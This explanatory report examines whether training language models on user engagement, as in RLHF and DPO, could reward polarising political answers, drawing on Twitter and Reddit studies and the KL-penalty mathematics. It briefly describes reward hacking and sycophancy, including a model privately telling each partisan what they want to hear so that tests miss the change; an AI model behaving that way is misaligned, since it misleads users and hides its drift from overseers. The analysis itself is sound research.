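# Does training AI on user engagement reward polarising political content, as retweets do?

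## How engagement becomes a reward for people and for AI models

Engagement is the record of how people react to what an online service shows them. It includes clicks, likes, replies, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer and a return visit the next day. On Twitter (now X), it also includes retweets, which share another user's post with one's own followers. Social media companies use engagement to decide which posts each user sees. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT can also use it to train the model that writes the answers. Critics of social media have long suspected that engagement rewards polarising content, meaning political content that attacks the other side or takes a one-sided position. If they are right about posts, the same reward might shape what an AI model writes.

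Suppose a political commentator publishes two posts about a vote on pensions. One explains what each party wanted and why. The other accuses the opposing party of robbing the old, and it gets ten times as many retweets. The commentator notices and, over the following months, writes more accusations and fewer explanations. Would a language model change in the same way if its developer trained it on users' reactions?

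### Three links

The commentator's story has three links. In the reaction link, the audience reacts more to the attack than to the explanation. In the learning link, the commentator learns from that difference. In the output link, the commentator's later posts contain more attacks. The story depends on all three links, and any one can fail while the others hold.

Learning from likes can change how often a person posts without changing what they say. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) treats likes as rewards in a model adapted from research on animals pressing a lever in a laboratory box. The person in the model weighs the effort of making a post against the likes missed by staying silent, and posts sooner when likes have been arriving at a higher rate. Only the waiting time between posts changes, so a commentator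 who learned in this way would post more often, in the same tone and with the same share of attacks.

A platform can also become more hostile without any author learning to be. If moderate commentators get few reactions and leave, the remaining accounts will be more hostile on average, even though their writing hasn't changed. A rise in polarising output is therefore weak evidence of learning unless a study has tracked the same accounts over time.

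Evidence about Twitter users does not settle any of these links for AI, so researchers have to establish each one again with evidence from AI systems. A retweet is public, so a person who retweets an attack also shows others which side they are on, whereas a thumbs-up under an assistant's answer is normally private and may come from someone who wanted help with a school essay. The learning also differs, because a developer decides which reactions enter the training data and what else the training should reward. And a model may start out so unlikely to attack anyone that a modest reward for attacks hardly changes its answers.

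### A person, a recommender and a language model

People on social media can see how many likes and shares their posts get. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues distinguish two ways people might come to express more outrage. In reinforcement learning, people repeat what got them likes and shares. In norm learning, they match the tone that seems normal among the people around them. Norm learning can happen without any likes, since a newcomer whose feed is full of attacks may start attacking before receiving one. People also have convictions, employers and reputations, any of which may influence what they post more than likes do.

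A recommender chooses and orders existing posts for each user, usually by predicted engagement. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report on the code that X released, the ranking model uses a user's past engagement to predict the probability of 15 reactions to each candidate post. These include positive reactions, such as a favourite, reply or repost, and negative ones, such as blocking, muting or reporting the author. The system then combines the probabilities into one score, using a separate weight for each reaction.

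Whether a ranking favours political attacks depends on the weights the company chooses as well as on the audience. An insulting post can draw replies from the people it insults, and a formula that counts every reply in a post's favour will reward the post for angering them. Blocks and mutes have the opposite effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, and that platforms tend to change such weights often.

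For a recommender, the output link concerns what people see. A recommender can fill a feed with attacks by moving them to the top, even if every author writes as before. Its ranking also affects how many likes each post gets, so it can strengthen the lesson that human commentators draw from their like counts.

With a language model, by contrast, feedback changes the text itself. The model writes an answer piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece, and training alters those probabilities. A user's thumbs-up has an effect only if the developer later includes it in training, along with many other people's reactions. The commentator responds to one set of followers, whereas a developer may combine the reactions of people who would never follow the same accounts and use them to train one model for everybody.

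### How a language model learns from feedback

The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they used RLHF at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

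The researchers first hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then used examples for about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune GPT-3. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. A ranking can be split into preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a record of which answer the person preferred. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.

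Next came the reward model, a model that predicts how people would react to an answer and expresses the prediction as a single number. A common way to fit it, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their two scores:

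$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y₁* and *y₂* are the answers and *r* is the score. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. If they differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer is preferred about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible.

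Ordinary users can supply the scores instead of contractors. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model at Meta to chatbot users' heart reactions. The difference matters for the reaction link because paid raters follow instructions that users have never seen. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

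In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to judge these answers. The usual objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

The symbol π stands for the model in training, and π with the subscript "ref" stands for a frozen copy of the starting model. Training changes the model to maximise the average score of its answers minus β times its distance from the starting model. The subtracted part is called the KL penalty because the distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, one takes answers from the new model, divides each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms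 of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the new model often gives answers that the starting model would almost never have given. The developer sets β, and a larger β holds the model closer to its starting behaviour.

The KL penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model that maximises only the learned score may exploit those mistakes. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve its intended purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and large numbers of special characters among the signs that a training run has gone wrong, and describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard as of 2026.

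Rafailov and colleagues show that this objective has an exact solution. In the best possible model, the probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by *e* raised to the power *r*/β, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that a starting model, asked about the pensions vote, gives a balanced answer nine times in ten and attacks a party one time in ten, and that the attack scores one point higher. The table gives the share of attacks after ideal training, which real training only approximates.

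| Share of attacks before training | Score of the attack, relative to the balanced answer | β | Share of attacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point higher | 1 | 23% |
| 10% | 1 point higher | 0.5 | 45% |
| 10% | 1 point higher | 0.25 | 86% |
| 10% | 1 point lower | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 1 point higher | 0.5 | 0.07% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the mathematics. Training on reactions can push the model either way, so attacks become rarer if the people who react prefer balance. With a weak penalty, the model can attack more often than people prefer the attack. In the third row, 73% of people would choose the attack, but the model produces it 86% of the time. A model that almost never attacked at the start will still almost never attack, unless the reward is large or β is small. The penalty does not depend on political content, so it limits moves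 towards courtesy as well as moves towards insult.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves the best model unchanged. So if users gave more thumbs-ups in conversations about elections than in those about cooking, this alone would not push the model towards politics. Unlike a commentator, who can switch from explaining budgets to covering scandals, an assistant mostly answers what its users ask, so the reward affects how it answers.

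Some developers use simpler procedures on the same kind of data. One is to train only on preferred answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes this procedure for a chat model in public use, with scores that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Rafailov and colleagues introduced another procedure, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while β still limits how far the model moves from the starting model.

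### Hostility, extremity and agreement

A model could become more polarising in one of several senses without changing in the others. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the government should raise the minimum wage.

A hostile answer attacks people, and can do so while supporting a mild policy, as in "A small rise would be sensible, but Republicans will block it because they despise anyone who works for a living." An extreme answer can be polite, as in "The government should abolish the minimum wage entirely, although I understand why many thoughtful people support it." Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the user's views. An assistant might tell a user who has complained that higher wages would ruin small shops that a rise would be a mistake, and tell a user who has complained about low pay that a rise is overdue. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant agrees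 with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Studies of social media measure different parts of this. Brady and colleagues count moral outrage, which they define as a feeling that someone has violated one's personal morals; emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt; and a reaction such as blaming someone or wanting to punish them. Outrage in this sense is close to hostility, but its target need not be a political opponent. One of their two samples is people who had tweeted about an airline that dragged a passenger off a plane.

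Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2018), in *Political Discourse on Social Media*, measure users' political position instead. They give each news site a score between 0 and 1, the share of its Facebook audience that identifies as conservative, and average the scores of the sites that a Twitter user links to. Users whose average is close enough to either end count as partisan. Tone doesn't affect the score, so a courteous user who links only to conservative sites is still partisan. The score is also a weak guide to how extreme a user's policy views are, because it reflects only where the news they share comes from.

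Hostile text is also distinct from affective polarisation, which is an attitude of dislike towards people in the other political party, as opposed to disagreement on issues. A feed may contain more insults without its readers coming to dislike their opponents more.

A model learning to agree with each user is the outcome with the weakest parallel on Twitter. A commentator can please most of their followers, but they all read the same post, while an assistant can give each user a different answer in private. If users reward agreement, a model might become one-sided with partisans, in whichever direction they lean, and stay moderate with moderates. Its answers could still look balanced when averaged over all users. Testing the model with political questions, without telling it anything about the user, would not reveal the change.

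## Do partisan accounts gain retweets and followers?

Twitter users can reward an account by retweeting its posts or following it. The evidence that partisan accounts gain retweets is much stronger than the evidence that they gain followers. Almost all of this evidence is observational, so it helps show whether partisan accounts get these rewards but is of little use for judging whether anyone learns from them.

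### The price of bipartisanship

Garimella and colleagues made the most direct comparison between partisan accounts and the rest. They assembled ten sets of tweets, five about politics and five about subjects such as food and *Game of Thrones*. Three of the political sets each centred on an event: a Democratic filibuster for gun control, a Supreme Court ruling on Obamacare and another on abortion in Texas. For each, they picked users who had tweeted about the topic at least five times in the week around the event, then collected those users' other tweets. They built a fourth set in the same way around the 2016 presidential election. The fifth was far larger, with about 2.6 billion tweets from 677,000 users who had retweeted presidential or vice-presidential candidates at least five times.

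Each user's political score is the average for the news sites they linked to, from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The researchers had scores for 500 sites, and the formula is:

$$p(u) = \frac{1}{|P_u|}\sum_{t \in P_u} \ell(t)$$

Here *P* with the subscript *u* is the set of the user's tweets that link to one of the sites, and ℓ(*t*) is the score of the site in tweet *t*. The user counts as partisan if

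$$\min\{\,p(u),\; 1-p(u)\,\} \le \delta$$

The threshold δ sets how close a user's average must be to either end of the scale for the user to count as partisan. The researchers tried six values between 0.20 and 0.45. Suppose a user posts ten links, six to a site with a score of 0.1 and four to a site with a score of 0.3. The average is 0.18, so the user is partisan even at the strictest threshold, 0.20. At the loosest, 0.45, the label covers everyone outside a narrow band in the middle. All other users count as bipartisan, including someone who divides their links equally between a very liberal site and a very conservative one. Bipartisan users tended to link to a wide range of sites, not only centrist ones.

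The researchers then compared the two groups at all six thresholds. The table lists a difference as "higher" if it was statistically significant for at least four of them in most datasets.

| Measure | What it records | Partisan users, compared with bipartisan users |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | How central the user is in the network of who follows whom within the dataset | Higher |
| Clustering coefficient | How many of the user's contacts are also linked to each other | Higher |
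| Degree | Number of links to other users within the dataset | Higher |
| Retweet rate | Share of the user's tweets with at least one retweet | Higher |
| Retweet volume | Median number of retweets per tweet | Higher |
| Favourite rate and volume | The same two measures for favourites (now likes) | Higher |
| Followers | Follower count on the user's profile | No reliable difference |
| Accounts followed, tweets posted, age of account | Other details from the profile | No reliable difference |

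Garimella and colleagues call the disadvantage of bipartisan users the "price of bipartisanship". This disadvantage was fairly small for retweet rate, and smaller than for PageRank and clustering.

In the table, partisans were better connected among people who tweet a lot about politics, but they had no reliable advantage in total followers. PageRank and degree are based only on who follows whom within the dataset, whereas the follower count on a profile includes everyone on Twitter. Partisans may still have had more or fewer total followers, because follower counts are so uneven that a few celebrities can dominate an average, and a modest difference could easily go undetected.

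Press coverage blurred this distinction. Science News' *For popularity on Twitter, partisanship pays* reported that partisans have "more followers of a similar mindset", which loosely describes the network results. The article ended by warning readers that they might lose followers if they tweeted more moderately, but the comparison of follower counts does not support this.

Another result suggests that posting one-sided links may not be enough to win retweets. Garimella and colleagues use the term "gatekeepers" for partisan users who followed accounts from both sides but posted links from only one. Gatekeepers were central in the network, but their contacts were less closely linked to one another, and they had no consistent advantage in retweets or favourites. Perhaps a partisan needs a close community of like-minded users to pass the posts on. The result is hard to interpret, though, because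 the study compared gatekeepers with all other users, including other partisans.

### Posts about the other side

None of these measures takes account of tone, so to find out whether attacks earn retweets, researchers have to look at the posts themselves.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by US news organisations and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to liberals or conservatives, such as "leftist", "Republican" or the name of a politician. They then estimated how retweets and shares varied with each extra word, adjusting for the account's number of followers and for whether the post was itself a retweet or contained a link, a picture or a video. On Twitter, they found the following:

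| Accounts | Change in retweets for each word about the other side | Change in retweets for each word about the account's own side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal news media | +46% | +10% |
| Conservative news media | +29% | +23% |
| Democrats in Congress | +113% | −25% |
| Republicans in Congress | +180% | −15% |

Politicians gained most from naming their opponents and lost retweets when they named their own side. For conservative news media, words about opponents and words about their own side made almost the same difference. On Facebook, each word about the other side was associated with 35% to 65% more shares, depending on the group of accounts. On average across all the data, each such word was associated with 67% more retweets and shares, compared with 14% for a word expressing negative emotion and 10% for a word that was both moral and emotional.

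A word count can't distinguish an attack from a neutral mention. One of the most popular posts in the liberal media data simply announced that the House had impeached Donald Trump, while another accused Vice President Mike Pence of lying. On Facebook, each additional word about the other side was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions but no clear change in "love" reactions, so many of these posts probably did provoke hostility. General labels such as "leftist" predicted sharing at least as well as the names of famous politicians, so the effect was not confined to Trump's name.

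The study does not report a result on followers, because Rathje and colleagues used follower count only to adjust their estimates. They also pooled posts from many accounts, so if politicians who often write about their opponents are more popular for some other reason, that reason, rather than their words, explains part of the estimated effect.

A similar pattern appears outside the United States, in Sweden, which has more than two large parties. *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) compares politicians' negative tweets about other parties with positive tweets about their own. With other factors held constant, a negative tweet drew an estimated 15.1 retweets and a positive one 9.0. For likes, the estimates were 9.1 and 2.9, a larger relative gap.

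### Retweets without new followers

If attacks earn retweets, they might also bring an account new followers by showing it to more people. Fossen and Schweidel's *Emotionality in Political Social Media Communications* tested the related idea that emotional language attracts both engagement and followers for US senators. The study used more than 70,000 posts from 2018, according to *Emotional Tweets by Politicians Don’t Always Win Followers and Can Backfire* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal. It related the posts' content to retweets and other engagement, and separately to the net change in each senator's followers.

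Emotional posts could bring more engagement, and negative emotions such as anger were more likely to produce reactions than happiness or excitement. But emotional language brought less engagement to senators with politically diverse audiences. Emotional posts also did not attract followers, whose growth depended more on factors such as a post's topic.

This is the best available evidence on follower growth, but emotion is not the same as partisanship. A senator can write emotionally about a flood and unemotionally about the other party. A net change in followers can also hide gains and losses. If an angry post attracted a thousand partisans and drove away a thousand moderates, the total would stay the same while the audience became more partisan.

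Following and retweeting may show different patterns because people are much choosier about what they retweet than about whom they follow. *Retweets Amplify the Echo Chamber Effect* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022) examines this using an unusually complete record of 5,599 Twitter users and every account they followed. Most researchers use retweets alone because they are easy to collect, whereas tracing who follows whom takes many requests to Twitter. The data are from 2014, when Twitter still showed posts in chronological order, so a ranking algorithm could not have produced the results.

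About 90% of these users retweeted fewer than a tenth of the accounts they followed. On average, almost a third of the accounts a user retweeted were ones they did not follow. People can therefore retweet a post without following its author, and an account can have many followers who rarely retweet it.

Rao and colleagues next scored users from moderate to hardline, using ratings of the news sites they linked to and treating the hard left and hard right alike. Then they compared what each user would see from all the accounts the user followed with what the user would see from only the accounts they had retweeted.

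| Users | What the study counted | From accounts they followed | From accounts they retweeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardline | Share of political material that was hardline | 46% | 51% |
| Moderate | Share of political material that was moderate | 61% | 67% |

Hardline users followed a more varied set of accounts than they retweeted, and were more likely to retweet the hardline ones. Of the followed accounts that they retweeted, 49% were hardline, compared with 31% of those they never retweeted. The retweeted accounts also posted more often, which gave them more chances of a retweet, but the researchers concluded that activity alone could not explain the pattern. They attributed it to selective attention, although their data recorded what people retweeted and not what they read.

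Moderate users, by contrast, retweeted mostly moderates. Retweeting therefore favours accounts that resemble the retweeter, rather than extreme accounts in general. It helps extreme accounts if hardline users do more than their share of retweeting. The sample was mostly liberal and came from people discussing ballot measures in California, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

A small number of users can supply a large part of an account's retweets. Pournaki, Gaisbauer and Olbrich (2025), in *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X*, examined 19 million German-language tweets on trending topics from 2021 to 2023. They found little overlap between influencers, whose posts receive the most retweets, and multipliers, who retweet the most. Multipliers selectively retweeted posts that matched their own political position, and the researchers argue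 that this helped make German Twitter look more divided than the public does in surveys. A partisan account with a few hundred devoted multipliers could earn many retweets without gaining many followers.

### Debates with no clear partisan advantage

In the first ten days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, users who tweeted in support of both sides did not have the lowest engagement. In *Echo Chambers within the Russo-Ukrainian War*, Zhang, Haq and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to label about 17 million English-language tweets as pro-Russia, pro-Ukraine or unclear. They called a user bipartisan if at least 20% of the user's tweets supported Russia and at least 20% supported Ukraine. They measured engagement by dividing each user's average retweets per tweet, and average likes per tweet, by the user's follower count.

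| Group | Number of users | Retweets per tweet, relative to followers | Likes per tweet, relative to followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Ukraine | 1,276,671 | 78.9 | 0.001 |
| Bipartisan | 130,170 | 115.6 | 0.027 |
| Pro-Russia | 65,380 | 146.3 | 0.044 |

On both measures, bipartisan users did better than the pro-Ukraine majority and worse than the pro-Russia minority. If bipartisanship carried a general penalty, they would be expected to do worse than both. Because the researchers divided by follower count, the figures don't show which group had more followers.

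The retweet figures are probably an unreliable measure of how well users' own posts did. An average of 79 retweets per tweet for every follower is implausibly high, especially with almost no likes. About 79% of the tweets were retweets of other people's posts, and Twitter's data give a retweet the original post's retweet count but not its likes, so the averages may reflect the popularity of the posts that users passed on. The results for likes are less open to this counting problem, but nearly 80% of users received no likes. The classifier also made many mistakes, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.70 out of 1, and some would have made one-sided users look bipartisan.

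Loru, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Ideology and polarization set the agenda on social media*, looked instead at whether some types of account get more retweets than others. They sorted prominent accounts in Twitter debates about the COP26 climate conference, COVID-19 and Ukraine by hand into categories such as media, activists and politicians. No category received reliably more retweets than another. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, the distribution of retweets looked much the same.

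This shows that being an activist rather than a journalist made little difference among accounts that were already successful. The researchers started with the 1% of accounts that received the most retweets, so they could not tell whether activists reach that group more easily. They also did not compare one-sided accounts with balanced ones. Ideology did divide users, most of whom retweeted accounts from only one of two opposing camps. An activist could be as popular with one camp as a newspaper was with the other.

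### Other explanations for the retweets

Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) point out in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* that most research on political language and engagement is correlational, which makes it unclear why the language attracts engagement. Something else may produce both the partisan post and the retweets.

A study of US state legislators shows how much the answer can change once researchers allow for this. In *Political Elites in the Attention Economy*, Biswas, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected about 4 million tweets that legislators posted in 2020 and 2021, along with almost half a million Facebook posts. A classifier labelled less than 1% of the tweets uncivil, meaning rude or disrespectful. These tweets seemed to attract more engagement, measured as the sum of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The median uncivil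 tweet by a Democrat had 14 of these interactions, compared with 8 for all Democrats' tweets. Among Republicans the figures were 7 and 6.

The researchers then matched uncivil tweets with civil ones that were similar in content, timing and author characteristics. They also measured how each tweet did relative to its author's usual tweets over the previous two weeks. On this measure, uncivil tweets received less attention. The higher medians presumably came from the subjects, timing and authors associated with incivility, not from the incivility itself.

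On both platforms, posts that linked to low-credibility news sites gained attention for Republicans and lost it for Democrats. The effects of incivility and low credibility were mostly stronger for the most ideologically extreme legislators. But on Twitter, only 19 Democrats linked to low-credibility sites, 188 times in all, and 40 Republicans accounted for another 6,660 links, so the low-credibility estimates are based on very few people.

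The incivility result does not directly contradict that of Rathje and colleagues. A politician can politely accuse the other party of betraying the country, and a rude tweet need not mention a party, so attacks on opponents might earn retweets while rudeness puts people off. Biswas and colleagues also combined retweets with other interactions, so they did not show that uncivil tweets received fewer retweets in particular. Their matching left some imbalance in party and state, and could not account for promotion by the platform's algorithm.

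Events can change within days which political posts get the most engagement. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) examined 62,118 Facebook posts by US politicians, commentators and news outlets in July 2024. The language model GPT-4o was used to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other side or solidarity with their own. Before a gunman shot Trump on 13 July, conservatives' hostile posts got 43% more engagement than their other posts, and their solidarity posts got 36% more. After the shooting, hostility's advantage fell to 20% and solidarity's rose to 53%. Once Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July, hostility again had the larger advantage among conservatives, while among liberals solidarity overtook hostility, at 91% against 79%. Data from only the week after the shooting would have suggested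 that conservatives reward solidarity more than hostility.

Fame could also explain why some partisan accounts gain retweets and followers. In early 2016 Donald Trump had 6.58 million Twitter followers and Ted Cruz, his closest rival for the Republican nomination, had 0.88 million, according to *To Follow or Not to Follow* (2016). Trump's partisanship cannot explain the whole difference, since Cruz was also a combative conservative and Trump had spent years on television. Adjusting for follower numbers, as Rathje and colleagues did, removes only part of this problem, because journalists and opponents watch a famous politician's account even if they don't follow it.

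Posting volume may matter too. Biswas and colleagues found that legislators who posted more also had more interactions per post, so a partisan who tweets constantly might do well for that reason. Volume is less likely to explain why bipartisans did worse than partisans in Garimella and colleagues' study, which found no reliable difference in how many tweets the two groups posted. However, the study did not compare partisans and bipartisans who were similar in volume, fame and audience at the same time.

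A politician's audience may explain both the partisan tone and the retweets. A politician from a safe Republican district may attract mostly Republican followers, write what they want to read and receive many retweets from them. A colleague from a divided district may write more cautiously for a mixed audience that retweets less in general. Comparing the two would show a link between partisanship and retweets even if neither could gain retweets by changing tone.

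Cause and effect could also run the other way, with early retweets turning a moderate account into a partisan one. Garimella and colleagues gave each user one political score for the whole period, even in the dataset that covers almost eight years, so their comparison cannot show whether the partisanship or the retweets came first.

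## How likes and retweets change what people post

Partisan accounts tend to earn more retweets, but this doesn't show that retweets made anyone more partisan. Researchers have studied whether they do by building a mathematical model of an author who wants likes and by observing how people respond when their feedback changes.

### An author who wants likes

On Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, users can see how many people liked their post but not how many disliked it. In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (2023), Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll built a model to find out whether this makes posts more extreme.

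The author in the model posts repeatedly about one political issue. Each post takes one of five positions, from strong support for one policy (position 1) to strong support for its rival (position 5). Positions 1 and 5 count as extreme, and position 3 is the centre. The author has 50 contacts, ten at each position, whose opinions never change. The author has no convictions and cares only about reactions to the posts.

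The author keeps a valuation of each position, written *V*, which reflects how well earlier posts there have done. The chance of posting at position *k* is:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{cV_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} e^{cV_i}}$$

The number *c* measures how sensitive an author is to feedback. An author with *c* close to zero chooses almost at random, while one with a large *c* nearly always picks the position with the highest valuation. The researchers set *c* to 0.3.

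Each contact may then react. If *d* is the number of steps between the contact's position and the post's, the chances that the contact approves or disapproves are:

$$P(\text{approve}) = 0.9\,e^{-d} \qquad\qquad P(\text{disapprove}) = 0.9\,\frac{e^{d}-1}{e^{4}-1}$$

A contact therefore approves of 90% of posts at their own position, 33% of those one step away and 12% of those two steps away. Disapproval is below 11% for posts up to two steps away, then rises to 32% at three steps and 90% at four, so almost all of it comes from contacts three or four steps from the post. On a platform with only a like button, contacts who approve click it and the rest do nothing. If there is also a dislike button, contacts who disapprove click that, and the few who both approve and disapprove don't react.

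The author's feedback, *F*, is half the number of likes minus half the number of dislikes, or simply half the number of likes if the platform doesn't count dislikes. The author uses it to update the valuation of the position just posted:

$$V_k^{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,V_k^{\text{old}} + b\,F$$

When *b* is at its default of 0.5, the latest post counts as much as everything the author previously knew about that position. The other four valuations don't change.

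At first all five valuations were equal, so 40% of posts were extreme. Over 20 posts, this share fell to 29% when authors saw only likes and to 10% when they also saw dislikes. Likes alone made these authors more moderate because a central post is never more than two steps from any contact, whereas an extreme post is three or four steps from many of them. Adding dislikes made the authors more moderate still, because extreme posts received most of the dislikes.

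### A different audience teaches a different lesson

These results depend on spreading the contacts evenly. The table gives the average reactions to one post for three audiences of 50 contacts, calculated for this report from the equations and default settings above. Konovalova and colleagues do not report these figures.

| Where the contacts stand | Likes, central post | Likes, extreme post | Likes minus dislikes, central post | Likes minus dislikes, extreme post |
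|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at each position | 18.1 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| 25 at each end | 6.1 | 22.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 40 at one end, 10 at the other | 6.1 | 36.2 (at the larger end) | 0.7 | 27.2 (at the larger end) |

With an even spread, centrist posts score higher on average than extreme ones when only likes count, and the gap is much larger when dislikes also count. If the author's valuations settled at these averages, the choice rule would make about 29% of posts extreme with likes only and 9% with both likes and dislikes, close to the simulated 29% and 10%.

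If the audience splits between the two ends, likes alone favour the extremes by almost four to one, because every extreme post strongly appeals to half the audience and the other half cannot register a dislike. By the same calculation, about 85% of posts would end up extreme. Counting dislikes removes this advantage and puts the centre very slightly ahead. The scores are then so close that the author would choose almost at random rather than learn to be moderate, and about 39% of posts would be extreme.

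A user with 40 contacts at one extreme would put about nine posts in ten there, even if the platform had a dislike button, because each of those posts would get 36 likes and about nine dislikes.

What an author learns from reactions therefore depends on who reacts and whether disapproval is counted. Partisan accounts had an advantage in retweets on Twitter, which fits a divided or one-sided audience better than one whose views are evenly spread.

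Konovalova and colleagues also tested other audiences. When 88% of contacts held one of the extreme opinions, counting dislikes strongly reduced extreme posts. When most contacts were moderate, counting them made less difference, because few people held opinions far enough from a post's to dislike it.

They also simulated authors from two opposing groups, whose contacts reacted less often to posts from the other group. After 50 posts, 38% of posts were extreme when contacts could only like them, and 19% when contacts could also dislike them. But some people enjoy annoying their opponents. When the simulated authors treated dislikes as a reward, 54% of posts were extreme, more than with likes alone.

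### Checking the model against people

The assumption that people react well to opinions near their own has reasonable support. Konovalova and colleagues examined tweets by 633 Spanish politicians from 2016 to 2019 and found that politicians were less likely to retweet a colleague's tweet the further it was from their own position. This held when they compared tweets by the same author, so politicians retweeting their friends does not fully explain the result. In an online study of 200 people, participants liked arguments about space travel that were close to their own view and disliked distant ones.

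Another 98 people imagined receiving various numbers of likes and dislikes and rated how likely they would be to post something similar. The researchers divided each person's usual range of likes into six levels and used the same levels for dislikes. Each additional level of likes raised the rating by about 6 points out of 100, and each level of dislikes lowered it by about 5. This supports giving likes and dislikes nearly equal weight, at least when people imagine the feedback.

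In the main experiment, 600 people chose among five options over 20 rounds and earned a bonus based on their points. The points came from the model's equations, with the contacts evenly spread. One group gained points for simulated likes, and the other also lost points for simulated dislikes. Extreme options made up 27% of choices in the first group and 13% in the second. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the difference in feedback caused the difference in choices. But the participants were choosing among options that paid money, not expressing opinions, and people with real political views may not give them up for likes as readily as they would give up a losing option in a game.

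Disapproval does count on Reddit, which subtracts downvotes from upvotes and displays the total. Dolan (2026), in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, reports on a study by Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram, who followed 17,525 users for 61 days. When downvotes took the score of an intensely worded comment below zero, its author tended to use milder language the next time they mentioned the same topic. Some of that change might have happened anyway, since people often write a calmer comment after an unusually heated one. Milder language also doesn't necessarily mean a more moderate position, and the model describes changes in position.

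Downvoted users kept posting. To estimate the effect of downvotes on posting, the researchers relied on people's tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. A fall in reputation score from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than a fall from 102 to 100, though both are two points. Users who had the more noticeable kind of fall posted more afterwards, apparently to win their points back, and kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them.

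### The same formula in language model training

The author's choice rule has the same form as the best possible result of training a language model with a KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the starting model. The solution that Rafailov and colleagues gave multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e* raised to the power *r*/β, then rescales. The rescaling is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of the odds between two answers. With π for the trained model and π with the subscript "ref" for the starting model, those odds are:

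$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The odds that the author posts at position *i* rather than position *k* are *e* raised to the power *c*(*Vᵢ* − *Vₖ*). The valuation *V* takes the place of the reward, and the sensitivity *c* takes the place of 1/β. The author starts with no preference among the positions, which corresponds to a starting model that gives every answer the same probability. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, in this special case, the KL penalty amounts to a bonus for variety.

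Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a balanced answer or attack a party, and the attack scores 0.1 higher. The attack becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the balanced answer if β is 0.1, and about 148 times as likely if β is 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to preferences, a gap of 0.1 means people choose the attack only 52.5% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough (a small β), training on this slight preference can therefore produce a model that almost always attacks.

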